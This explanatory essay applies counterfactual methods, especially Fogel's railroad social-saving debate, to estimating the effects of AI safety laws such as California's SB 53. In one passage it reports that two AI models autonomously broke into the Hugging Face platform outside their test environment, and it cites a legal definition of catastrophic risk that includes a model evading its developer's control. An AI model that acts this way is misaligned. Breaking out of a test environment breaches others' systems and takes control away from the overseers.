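# Estimating the effects of AI safety policy against what would have happened without it

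## What it means to estimate a policy's effect

Estimating the effect of a policy means comparing what happened under it with what would have happened without it. Economists do this for minimum wages and epidemiologists for vaccination campaigns. Economic historians have done it for whole technologies since the 1960s, when Robert Fogel calculated what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads. AI safety rules are a newer subject. The European Union and three American states have adopted laws for the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Supporters expect a disaster to be less likely than it would be without these laws, and opponents expect a useful technology to develop more slowly.

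One example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Did it delay the models released in 2026, or make them safer?

One episode shows why the record of that year does not settle the question. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, restricted the release of a new model called Mythos. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. A supporter of SB 53 could credit the law with the company's caution, and an opponent could blame it for holding back a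 product. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's own framework called for a restricted release, the company would have risked that penalty by ignoring it. But the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, that the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic might well have restricted Mythos without the law.

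### Defining the effect

Let Y₁ be the outcome in some place and period with the policy, and Y₀ the outcome in the same place and period without it. The effect of the policy is Y₁ − Y₀. For example, if a developer tested a model for 60 days before release under a law, and would have tested it for 45 days without the law, the law's effect on testing time is 15 days.

A researcher can measure at most one of Y₁ and Y₀ for the same state and year, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. California had SB 53 throughout 2026, so a researcher with the right records could measure Y₁ but not Y₀. In a state that rejected such a law, a researcher could measure Y₀ but not Y₁. Better data on California in 2026 would make the measurement of Y₁ more precise, but Y₀ would still have to be estimated from something else, such as an earlier year, another place, an economic model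 or a forecaster's judgement. The unobserved world is the counterfactual, and the course of events that a researcher assumes for it is the baseline.

A policy's estimated effect can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Countries A and B each had 10 major AI model releases last year. A then passed a safety law and B did not. This year A has 12 releases and B has 18.

Comparing A with its own past gives a baseline of 10 and an effect of +2, which would mean the law sped up releases. But that assumes A's releases would have stayed flat without the law, in a year when B's grew quickly. Comparing A with B gives a baseline of 18 and an effect of −6.

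Suppose two of B's 18 releases came from A's developers, who launched abroad to escape the law. This is a spillover, an effect of the policy on a place meant to serve as the unaffected comparison. Without the law, B would have had 16 releases, so the estimate changes to −4. Suppose also that A passed its law after a frightening accident, and that the same accident led one of A's developers to cancel a release of its own accord. The accident is a confounder, something that influences both the adoption of a policy and the outcome, and so distorts a simple comparison. Without the law, A would have had 15 releases, so the law's true effect on A is −3. The four release counts alone are not enough to work this out. The law's effect on the two countries together is a loss of one release, because two of the three models A lost were released in B.

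SB 53 raises all of these problems. Rising capability is a confounder because the bill's findings cite advances in AI models as a reason for the law, and the same advances give developers a reason to test more carefully even without a law. There may also be spillovers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else. If so, there is no unaffected American state to compare California with.

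Events that merely coincide with a law can distort a before-and-after comparison as much as a true confounder can. CSIS lists several such events in 2026 besides the Mythos release. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. On June 12 the federal government also blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Any of these could have changed when and how companies released models that year, with or without SB 53.

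### What an estimate has to specify

An estimate of a policy's effect needs to specify the policy, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, the place and the period. If any of these is left open, two careful researchers can agree on all the facts and still reach opposite results.

Overlap between state laws complicates the choice of which policy to evaluate. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California has most of what New York requires. Repealing either law alone might therefore change very little, but repealing both might change a good deal. In that case, adding the laws' separate effects would understate their combined effect.

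The choice of alternative matters at least as much. One alternative is no law at all, but companies could still have safety practices without one. Twenty AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what industry already does. This suggests that SB 53 has a small effect, though companies' promises are a poor guide to what they do. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that made the other four do what they had promised would have a real effect. A researcher could also compare SB 53 with a weaker law, such as one that required only incident reports.

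In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 almost certainly left developers freer to release models quickly than SB 1047 would have, though it may have slowed them a little compared with no law.

A policy's effect can also depend on the place and period measured. In the example of countries A and B, the loss was three releases in one country but one overall. A law might delay models in its first months, while developers set up their procedures, and hardly at all afterwards. Its effect on safety could instead grow over time, if regulators need years to learn how to use the information they receive.

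Estimates also differ in whether they are made before or after a policy takes effect. A before-the-fact estimate requires predicting what will happen both with the policy and without it, but it is available in time to influence a legislature's decision. An after-the-fact estimate can draw on evidence of what happened under the policy, so only the outcome without the policy is missing.

### Measuring progress and risk

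Of the four common measures of AI progress, release dates are the easiest to collect. They are public and exact, but developers choose them for business reasons and often use a model internally before selling it. A law could delay releases without slowing research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A statistical procedure estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test. Researchers can use such an index to express a slowdown as a length of time. If the best score normally rises 12 points a year, and a law leaves it 2 points below the baseline, the law has delayed progress by two months. This conversion is accurate only if the assumed trend is, and a benchmark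 no longer distinguishes between models once they solve nearly all of it.

The time horizon, which the testing organisation METR developed, has a more intuitive unit. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so the figures for the strongest models have wide margins of error.

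Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures an input rather than a result. All three state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked only three models above that threshold, all from 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list has no models from after SB 53 took effect, more likely because developers publish too little about their newer models for outsiders to estimate training compute than because the law stopped them from training models that large.

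Risk is harder to measure than progress. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. As of December 2026, no frontier model has caused mass deaths by helping to make such a weapon or by escaping control. The count was also zero before SB 53, but this is no evidence that the risk stayed the same, because a law could halve the chance of an event that would probably not have happened that year anyway.

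We can observe how much progress happened under a policy, but we can't observe how much risk there was, either with the policy or without it. We see only whether a disaster happened, not how probable it was. Smaller incidents provide some evidence, as do the disclosures that developers made in SB 53's first year. For example, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. But inferring the risk of large incidents from small ones requires a separate argument.

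### The laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year (Gao). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The EU has postponed its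 separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model it releases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers.

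New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (note in New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The state has already opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

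Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin only in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

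| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days, by severity, under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
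| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

After-the-fact estimates are therefore possible only for the EU provisions and SB 53, and those for SB 53 can cover eleven months. The first official annual summaries of incident reports are due from January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois. They will be anonymised and aggregated, so outside researchers will not be able to link incidents to particular companies. The laws may change before much evidence accumulates. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress for a federal law that would override them.

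Measuring from the date a law takes effect can also be misleading, because firms can act earlier. Morrison Foerster already advises developers to identify auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028. If a company added three weeks of testing in October 2025, just after Newsom signed SB 53, comparing its last releases of 2025 with its first of 2026 would show no change, even though the law had caused a three-week delay. A company that rushed out a model in December 2025 to avoid the new paperwork would cause the opposite error, because the law would seem to have reduced releases in early 2026 more than it did. Researchers can instead measure from the signing, or from when firms first expected a law. For SB 53, that could be as early as 2024, when the passage of SB 1047 gave companies reason to expect some form of regulation in California.

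## The social saving method and the dispute over railroads

Robert Fogel's study of American railroads is the best-known attempt to estimate a counterfactual. It deals with a technology instead of a law, but Fogel also had to estimate Y₀, the outcome without the thing under study. When he began, most historians assumed that railroads had made the United States rich. The economist Walt Rostow credited them with the country's "take-off" into self-sustaining growth in the 1840s. Fogel later said that he had expected to confirm this view. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) concluded instead that the United States of 1890 would have been only slightly poorer without railroads.

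Fogel argued that a technology can spread everywhere and still be worth little. Suppose railroads had been 1 percent cheaper than canals but otherwise identical. All the freight would have moved to the rails and the canals would have closed, yet the country would have gained only 1 percent of its shipping bill. Fogel therefore estimated how much more it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places by the next best means, and called this extra cost the social saving. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), a long reply to his critics, he noted that nineteenth-century legislators had made similar calculations when deciding whether to subsidise canals and railways.

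### Fogel's America without railroads

Fogel started with wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the East and the South. These goods made up 42 percent of agricultural income. The economic historian Lance Davis describes the procedure in a review essay on the book. Fogel estimated the surplus at ten Midwestern markets and the shortfall in nearly 200 trading areas that bought from them, then compared the cost of rail and water on 30 of the 825 possible routes. Water rates leave out some costs, so he added allowances for lost cargo, reloading, extra wagon trips, slow journeys, winter ice and canal construction. The social saving came to 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents in a year. It would have been only 1.3 percent even if the railroads had carried everything for free.

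Robert Fogel had meant to find the cheapest set of routes by linear programming, a mathematical technique for minimising a cost under constraints. He never solved the problem and instead chose the routes by guessing the solution.

Short hauls within a region mattered more, because the alternative there was often a horse-drawn wagon. Some farms lay so far from water that carting the crop out would have cost more than the crop was worth. No farmer would have paid that, so the full cost of carting overstates what the railroad was worth to such a farm. Fogel therefore made two estimates. Alpha assumed that every shipment still took place, and came to 2.5 percent of GNP. Beta assumed that farmers would abandon the remotest land, counted the lost value of that land instead, and came to 1.8 percent.

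He then considered how the country would have adapted without railroads. Using detailed maps of the terrain, he laid out 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth building. With these canals and some better roads, alpha fell to 1.2 percent of GNP and beta to 1.0 percent. The economic historian Paul David later calculated that the canals would have returned more than 50 percent a year on their cost, so it is easy to believe that someone would have built them.

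Fogel's total for farm goods was about 1.8 percent of GNP, or $214 million. Published summaries of the study often give much larger numbers because they cover more freight. Fogel extrapolated to all other freight, though not to passengers, and concluded that the total was at most 4.7 percent. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a review of the method, calls this extrapolation rather crude. Costa, Goldin and Margo (2013), in *In Memorium*, an obituary of Fogel, give 6 to 7 percent. They add the long-haul estimate of 0.6 percent to a short-haul estimate of 1.0 or 1.2 percent and multiply by four, which gives 6.4 or 7.2 percent. The larger figures therefore depend on how each writer scales up the detailed estimate for farm goods.

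Davis expresses the result as a delay. Without railroads, Americans would not have reached the income per person of January 1, 1890 until March 31. The conversion is useful because people who worry that safety rules will slow AI also tend to think in months lost.

The result depends heavily on what is assumed to replace the railroads. In a 1962 article, Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only substitute, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Even with canals available, 85 percent of his unadjusted short-haul saving came from replacing wagons. The busy trunk lines mostly ran where boats already provided decent service. Albert Fishlow, who studied the same railroads at about the same time, attributed only 8 percent of the total saving to the trunk lines. But Fishlow's total for 1890 was about double Fogel's, and Leunig concludes from this gap between two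 careful researchers' estimates that no single estimate is authoritative.

### The formula, and why it overstates

The social saving is the fall in price multiplied by the quantity that people buy after the fall:

social saving = (old price − new price) × new quantity

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. But some of those people may be buying only because the price fell, which would make this estimate of the benefit too high.

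Suppose the price of a service drops from $10 to $5, and sales rise from 500 to 1,000. The social saving is $5 × 1,000, or $5,000. But 500 of those sales are new, made to buyers who didn't think the service was worth $10. Someone who would have paid at most $6 gains only $1 from the change, but the social saving includes $5 for that sale. Economists usually measure the gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. The gap between the two measures depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1 percent. In this example total spending is $5,000 at any price, so the elasticity is −1. Consumer surplus therefore rises by $5,000 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about $3,470, which is 69 percent of the social saving.

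The figures below come from Leunig's general formula for the ratio. The column for an elasticity of −2 shows the ratio when buyers respond more strongly to price.

| New price as a share of the old | Consumer surplus ÷ social saving, elasticity −1 | Consumer surplus ÷ social saving, elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 95% | 90% |
| A half | 69% | 50% |
| A fifth | 40% | 20% |
| A tenth | 26% | 10% |

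The two measures agree when demand doesn't respond to price. Leunig's example is smog tests, which few Californians buy more often than the law requires. The measures also stay close for a modest improvement to something people already buy in large amounts. They differ most for a major invention, because its price falls a long way, few people bought the service before, and demand often turns out to be elastic. For passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865, the economic historian James Foreman-Peck estimated that the price of travel had fallen by at least 8 to 1 since the days of the stagecoach, and that the elasticity of demand was −1.3. On those figures, the social saving is 4.5 times the true gain. On his alternative figures, a fall of 12 to 1 and an elasticity of −1.5, it is 7.7 times.

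This upward bias suited Fogel's purpose, because an overestimate that is still small supports his claim that railroads were not indispensable. Leunig defends the method on this ground. A large social saving is therefore much weaker evidence than a small one, since some or most of it may be spending that would never have taken place at the old price. Fogel accepted the criticism in 1979 and reported that an elasticity of −1 would cut his saving on farm goods by 28 percent.

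### The objections and Fogel's replies

The formula uses prices, but society gains only when costs fall. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, imagined a canal that charges 20 cents to move a ton of wheat one mile, at an extra cost of 5 cents. If a railroad with the same 5-cent cost offers the trip for 6 cents, the price gap is 14 cents a ton-mile, yet the country has saved no labour or materials. Shippers keep 14 cents that used to go to the canal's owners. McClelland concluded that the measurements "bear no direct relationship to what they claim to measure".

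Fogel's water rates were also a problem because he took them from 1890, when boats had been competing with trains for decades. McClelland pointed out that this competition had forced many canals to cut their charges, and that canals with no rival might have charged monopoly prices. If so, the 1890 rates understate what shippers would have paid without railroads.

Fogel replied that state and private canals earned 1.3 percent in 1889 on what they had cost to build, which doesn't look like monopoly profit. At the start of 1883, the New York canals had 4,749 registered boats and almost as many boat owners. He added that a monopoly markup mainly moves income from one group to another, so it mostly doesn't belong in a measure of what society as a whole saved. If instead the railroads charged more than their costs, correcting for this would raise the saving on farm goods only from 1.78 to 1.93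 percent of GNP.

The low canal profits are weaker evidence than they look, because the canals earned them in competition with railroads. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001), the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz found that dock workers' unions controlled the places where cargo changed boats, such as New Orleans and New York, and secured wages two to three times those of other freight handlers. The unions also kept slow working methods. After railroads gave shippers an alternative, some New Orleans unions changed their rules to speed up work by 20 percent. Slow work wastes labor, so Fogel's reply about income transfers doesn't cover it. Holmes and Schmitz expected a full calculation to give a figure much larger than 5 percent, but they didn't do that calculation.

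McClelland also doubted that canals could have absorbed all the extra traffic at the same cost per ton. Rates on the Erie Canal fluctuated widely during the Civil War, when shippers complained of overcrowding. Fogel's case was stronger on this point. Doubling the construction cost of his hypothetical canals would raise the saving on farm goods only from 1.8 to 1.9 percent of GNP. If some of the rivers were too shallow for the traffic, building 5,000 miles of parallel canals would add another tenth of a percentage point. Fishlow noted that in McClelland's own data, canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863, but rates ended the period almost unchanged.

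The economist Stanley Lebergott argued from the opposite side that the saving had to be zero. He reasoned that boats and trains were both still carrying wheat in 1890, and no shipper would knowingly pay more for the same service, so their full costs must have been equal. That would be true if the two services were perfect substitutes. Fogel tested whether they were, using data on grain shipments from 1868 to 1898, and estimated that a 1 percent rise in rail rates increased the demand for lake shipping by about 1 percent. If they had been perfect substitutes, a small rise would have moved all the grain to boats.

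David's main objection was that freight prices don't capture the gains to industries that used transport. If factories produce more cheaply as they grow, and railroads let them grow by reaching distant customers, then railroads also lower the cost of manufactured goods. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig notes that David named no industries where this had happened, and offers the example of Sears, a mail-order company whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and which could hardly have supplied customers across the country by canal boat. Fogel answered that gains as large as David suggested would require far larger economies of scale than economists had found in American manufacturing. The best candidate he could find was steel, because railroads bought the cheap Bessemer steel that only large plants made. The extra gain there was at most $7 million,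 or 0.06 percent of GNP. This is good evidence against the factor of ten, but a smaller correction could still be justified.

Fogel measured one year, which is a poor guide to a technology's effect over its lifetime. Patrick O'Brien's survey of the debate, *The New Economic History of Railways* (1977), distinguished the cost of replacing railroads in a given year from their contribution to the growth rate, and placed Fogel's estimate between the two. David had raised a related point, which Livet summarises in *L'usage des raisonnements contrefactuels en histoire* (2012). Investment in railroads earned much more than investment in waterways, so a country limited to canals would have had less reason to invest. It might have grown more slowly, and a small annual loss of growth compounds over decades.

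Two British studies show how an estimate for a single date can mislead. Nick von Tunzelmann put the value of steam engines in 1800 at about 0.2 percent of national income. Dan Bogart put the value of turnpikes (toll roads) in 1815 at 1.65 percent or more. Leunig finds nothing wrong with either study, but together they would imply that toll roads mattered eight times as much to Britain as steam power, which is hard to believe of the nineteenth century as a whole. Britain had few steam engines in 1800, and a calculation for 1850 would have given a very different result.

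### Whether an imagined past is history

Some historians objected to any study of what might have happened. E. H. Carr called it a parlor game, and David Hackett Fischer listed it among historians' fallacies, according to the economic historian Hansen (2016). Fritz Redlich made the most careful version of the objection in *"New" and Traditional Approaches to Economic History and Their Interdependence* (1965). He distinguished hypotheses, which are guesses about the real world that evidence can refute, from what he called figments. A figment is an assumption the researcher knows to be false, such as an America without railroads, so evidence can't test it.

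Redlich also thought that Fogel's imagined America without railroads was impossible. Engineers had already built efficient steam engines and put them in boats, and wagons had run on rails long before. Sooner or later someone would have put a steam engine on wheels. He therefore classed Fogel's book as a model, or "quasi history". He still saw a use for such models, which he compared to a flashlight that may help a historian notice something in the real evidence. He thought it would be better to ask at what point growth would have stopped for lack of transport.

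That question is itself about a world without railroads. Redlich tentatively answered that growth in the United States would have halted much earlier than in England, or that the country might have split into several national economies. This illustrates the strongest reply to the critics, that any claim about causes implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise. McClelland, a critic of Fogel's numbers, conceded that historians who call railroads "decisive" are making such a claim whether they admit it or not. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr did the same when he maintained that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him.

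The reply shows that historians can't avoid imagined worlds, but it doesn't show that Fogel's was a good one. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster asked which imagined worlds a researcher is entitled to use. Fogel needed a theory to calculate what shipping and incomes would have been without railroads. Elster required such a theory to be weak enough to allow the imagined change and strong enough to yield a definite conclusion about it. These requirements are in tension, because a theory of invention that could predict the transport of 1890 in detail might also imply that someone was bound to invent the railroad, as Redlich believed. The theory would then rule out the world the researcher wants to explore. Without a theory of invention, a researcher has to judge what else to remove along with the railroad. Elster argued in 1975 that a country that had failed to invent the locomotive would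 probably not have invented the internal combustion engine either. That matters little for freight in 1890 but a great deal for the following fifty years. Livet reports that Elster later came to doubt whether such links between inventions are so regular.

Economic historians were less troubled by this than philosophers. Engerman (1980), in *Counterfactuals and the new economic history*, saw little disagreement in principle between Elster and scholars like Fogel, and thought the active disputes were about facts and magnitudes. The railroad debate mostly supports this view, since the arguments that changed the estimate were about canal profits, dock wages and the elasticity of demand.

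Elster's condition helps in choosing the imagined world. Lebow adds a reason to prefer small departures from what happened. If a chain of reasoning has five steps and each is 50 percent likely, the conclusion has only a 3 percent chance of being right. Imagining a world without railroads takes many steps, while imagining California without SB 53 takes only one, and an easy one, since Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Redlich's complaint that the imagined world could not have happened has little force against an estimate of that law's effects, but more against an attempt to imagine the 2020s without AI.

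### Valuing a delayed AI model

The method seems best suited to comparing a product with its predecessor. Leunig's example is the Model T, whose price Ford cut from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916 after introducing the production line. After adjusting for inflation, the fall was $786 a car, and Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so the social saving was about $453 million, or 1 percent of American national income. The old price is on record, so the calculation doesn't require a hypothetical canal network. The formula probably still overstates the gain. If the elasticity of demand were −1, consumer surplus would be a little over half that sum.

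The same method could value an AI model that a rule has kept off the market. Suppose a law delays a new model by three months. Businesses would have used it for 40 million tasks a month at $1 each, and the best model already on sale does the same tasks for $1.50 each. The lost social saving is $0.50 × 40 million × 3, or $60 million. If the price elasticity of demand were −1, businesses would buy fewer tasks at the higher price, and their true loss would be about $49 million.

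A researcher would need four things for a real estimate of this kind. The first is a price for each finished task, because developers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, and a weaker model may need several attempts or a person to correct its work. Lebergott's argument is a useful check, since two models that sell side by side at very different prices for what looks like the same task probably don't deliver the same work.

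The researcher also needs to know how much people would have used the model during the delay. Fogel could look up what railroads carried in 1890, but nobody outside the developer used the model where it was delayed. Usage in its first three months on sale could serve as a proxy, as could usage in America if the delay affected only Europe. Neither is exact, because demand for AI changes quickly.

The substitute has to be priced as it would have been without the new model, which is the same problem as with the water rates. If a rival cuts its prices when the new model appears, prices from after the release will make the substitute look too cheap and the loss too small. Prices from before the release avoid this, but they may be out of date by the time the delay ends. Prices may also be below cost if companies are subsidising their models to win customers. Government subsidies caused the same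 problem with some canals.

The hardest requirement is to identify the next best alternative. If a rival's model is nearly as good, customers lose little from a delay, however popular the delayed model later becomes. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) draws the general lesson that a new technology's success proves it had some advantage but not how large that advantage was. For tasks that no earlier model can do, the alternative may be a skilled person. If the person charges $100 and the model $2, then at a demand elasticity of −1 the true gain is only 8 percent of the social saving. The formula would overstate the loss from delaying such a model more than twelvefold, and these are the models whose delay opponents of regulation fear most.

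David's objection, by contrast, suggests that a social saving calculation could understate the losses from a three-month delay, because it counts only what customers save on the tasks they buy. A business that can automate a task may reorganise everything around it, and a developer may use its model to build the next one, so the delay could have effects long after the model's release. Some of these later losses will not occur if the rule restricts only public release and the developer keeps using the model internally.

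The formula also leaves out the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. If a model were as good at finding software flaws as Mythos reportedly is, a security team might use it to find and repair them, and a criminal gang might use it to break into hospitals. Both would save money compared with hiring experts, and the formula would count the gang's saving as a benefit to society. It would omit the hospitals' losses because the hospitals never bought the service.

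A researcher could subtract an estimate of the harm, but that estimate would have to come from a source other than prices. Prices reflect what customers will pay for a model's help, and a customer who does not care about the danger to strangers will pay as much for a dangerous model as for a safe one. To value the protection that a delay provides, a researcher would need the probability of an attack with and without the delay, and the damage an attack would do.

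## Modelling a whole economy without the technology

Fogel estimated the value of railroads from freight rates. Another method is to compare counties that got railroads with counties that did not. This shows how much more the counties with railroads gained than the others, which can be very different from how much the country gained as a whole.

Suppose two counties have 100 factories each when a railroad reaches one of them. If ten new factories open along the line, the counties end up with 110 and 100, a difference of 10. If ten factories move there from the other county instead, they end up with 110 and 90, a difference of 20. The railroad looks twice as valuable in the second case, although the country gained no factories. The difference between the counties is a relative effect, and the change in the national total is an aggregate effect.

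By 1890 railroads ran almost everywhere in the United States, and even counties without track traded with counties that had it, so no county shows what the country would have been like without railroads. Estimating the aggregate effect therefore requires a model of the whole economy, a set of equations for where people live, what they produce and how much they trade. The researcher fits the equations to the country as it was, then solves them again with the railroads removed.

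### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) built such a model for American farming in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, an article that shares its title with Fogel's book. They started with a map of the country's rivers, canals, lakes, sea routes, railroads and wagon routes. They then used Fogel's freight rates to calculate the cheapest route between every pair of counties. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer onto or off a train or boat cost 50 cents a ton. The research organisation NBER publishes the maps and the county-to-county costs, so anyone can rerun the calculation with different rates.

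Donaldson and Hornbeck summarised each county's position in one number, its market access, which measures how cheaply the county can trade with all the others, weighted by their size:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population × τ^−θ)

Here τ is the cost of goods on arrival divided by their price at departure. Donaldson and Hornbeck assumed an average price of $35 a ton, so goods that cost $3.50 a ton to ship have a τ of 1.1. The exponent θ measures how sharply trade falls as delivered prices rise, and they estimated it at 8.22.

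An invented farm county sells grain to a city of 100,000 people. Without a railroad, farmers cart the grain 40 miles to a river and send it 400 miles by boat, for about $12.20 a ton including transfers. A new railroad carries it 300 miles for about $2.89 a ton. In the formula, the city adds about 8,600 to the county's market access before the railroad and about 52,000 afterwards. Most of the saving comes from avoiding the wagon trip, as it did in Fogel's calculation.

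To link market access to money, Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared counties as the network grew from 1870 to 1890, and found that farmland gained value where market access rose. They used land values because, in their model, workers and capital move to wherever they earn most. A county whose trade becomes cheaper attracts newcomers until wages there buy no more than they do elsewhere. Land can't move, so the gain raises its price.

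Finally, they removed every railroad from the model, recalculated the routes and worked out what the land would have been worth. American farmland would have been worth 60 percent less, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2 percent of GNP.

This is close to Fogel's answer. His total of 1.8 percent for farm goods allows for new canals and better roads. Without that allowance, his long-haul and short-haul estimates add up to between 2.4 and 3.1 percent, and Hornbeck's later work puts Fogel's figure at 2.7 percent. The two studies disagree more about canals and roads. Fogel estimated that they would have removed a large part of the loss, but Donaldson and Hornbeck found that neither could have recovered much of it.

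### Gains that freight rates and land prices miss

The agreement between the totals is weaker support than it looks, because both studies share the assumption that each extra worker or ton of material adds exactly as much to output as it costs. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's model, the United States without railroads has 58 percent fewer people, but the annual loss is only 3.2 percent of GNP because the missing workers would have been paid exactly what they added to output.

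In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped this assumption. They compiled census records of factories' revenue and spending on materials, labour and capital, by county and industry, for 1860, 1870 and 1880. Spending averaged about 80 percent of revenue. They take the gap as a sign of misallocation, meaning that factories were using too few inputs, perhaps because they charged high markups or could not borrow enough to expand.

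Misallocation makes growth more valuable. Suppose a county's factories take in $100,000 a year and spend $80,000. If a railroad leads them to grow by a fifth, revenue rises by $20,000 and spending by $16,000, so they create an extra $4,000 of value without becoming more efficient. If their spending had equalled their revenue, the same growth would have added nothing. Fogel's method leaves out the $4,000 because it is not a saving on freight, and land prices don't reflect it because it goes to the factories' owners.

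The census records fit this account. Where market access rose 24 percent more between 1860 and 1880, factory revenue rose about 19 percent more, factory spending rose by a similar proportion, and the surplus of revenue over spending rose 20 percent more.

Those are relative effects. To estimate the aggregate effect, Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the measured gaps into a model like Donaldson and Hornbeck's and removed the railroads. The resulting loss of productivity in 1890 was 26.7 percent of GDP, or $3.2 billion, on top of the loss of about 3 percent that the earlier methods capture. The often-quoted figure of 25 percent comes from an earlier version, *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2019).

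A short calculation reproduces most of the 26.7 percent loss. The average gap across the economy was 13 cents per dollar of revenue. Without railroads, the country would have used about two-thirds less labour, materials and capital, a fall of 1.11 in natural logarithms. Total revenue was 1.6 times GDP, because a bolt of cloth is counted when a mill sells it and again as part of a shirt. Multiplying 0.13 by 1.11 and 1.6 gives about 0.23 in logarithms, or a loss of 21 percent. The rest comes from workers and materials shifting towards counties with smaller gaps.

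Davis put Fogel's result at a delay of three months of growth, whereas 26.7 percent is a delay of about twelve years at the rate manufacturing productivity was growing at the time.

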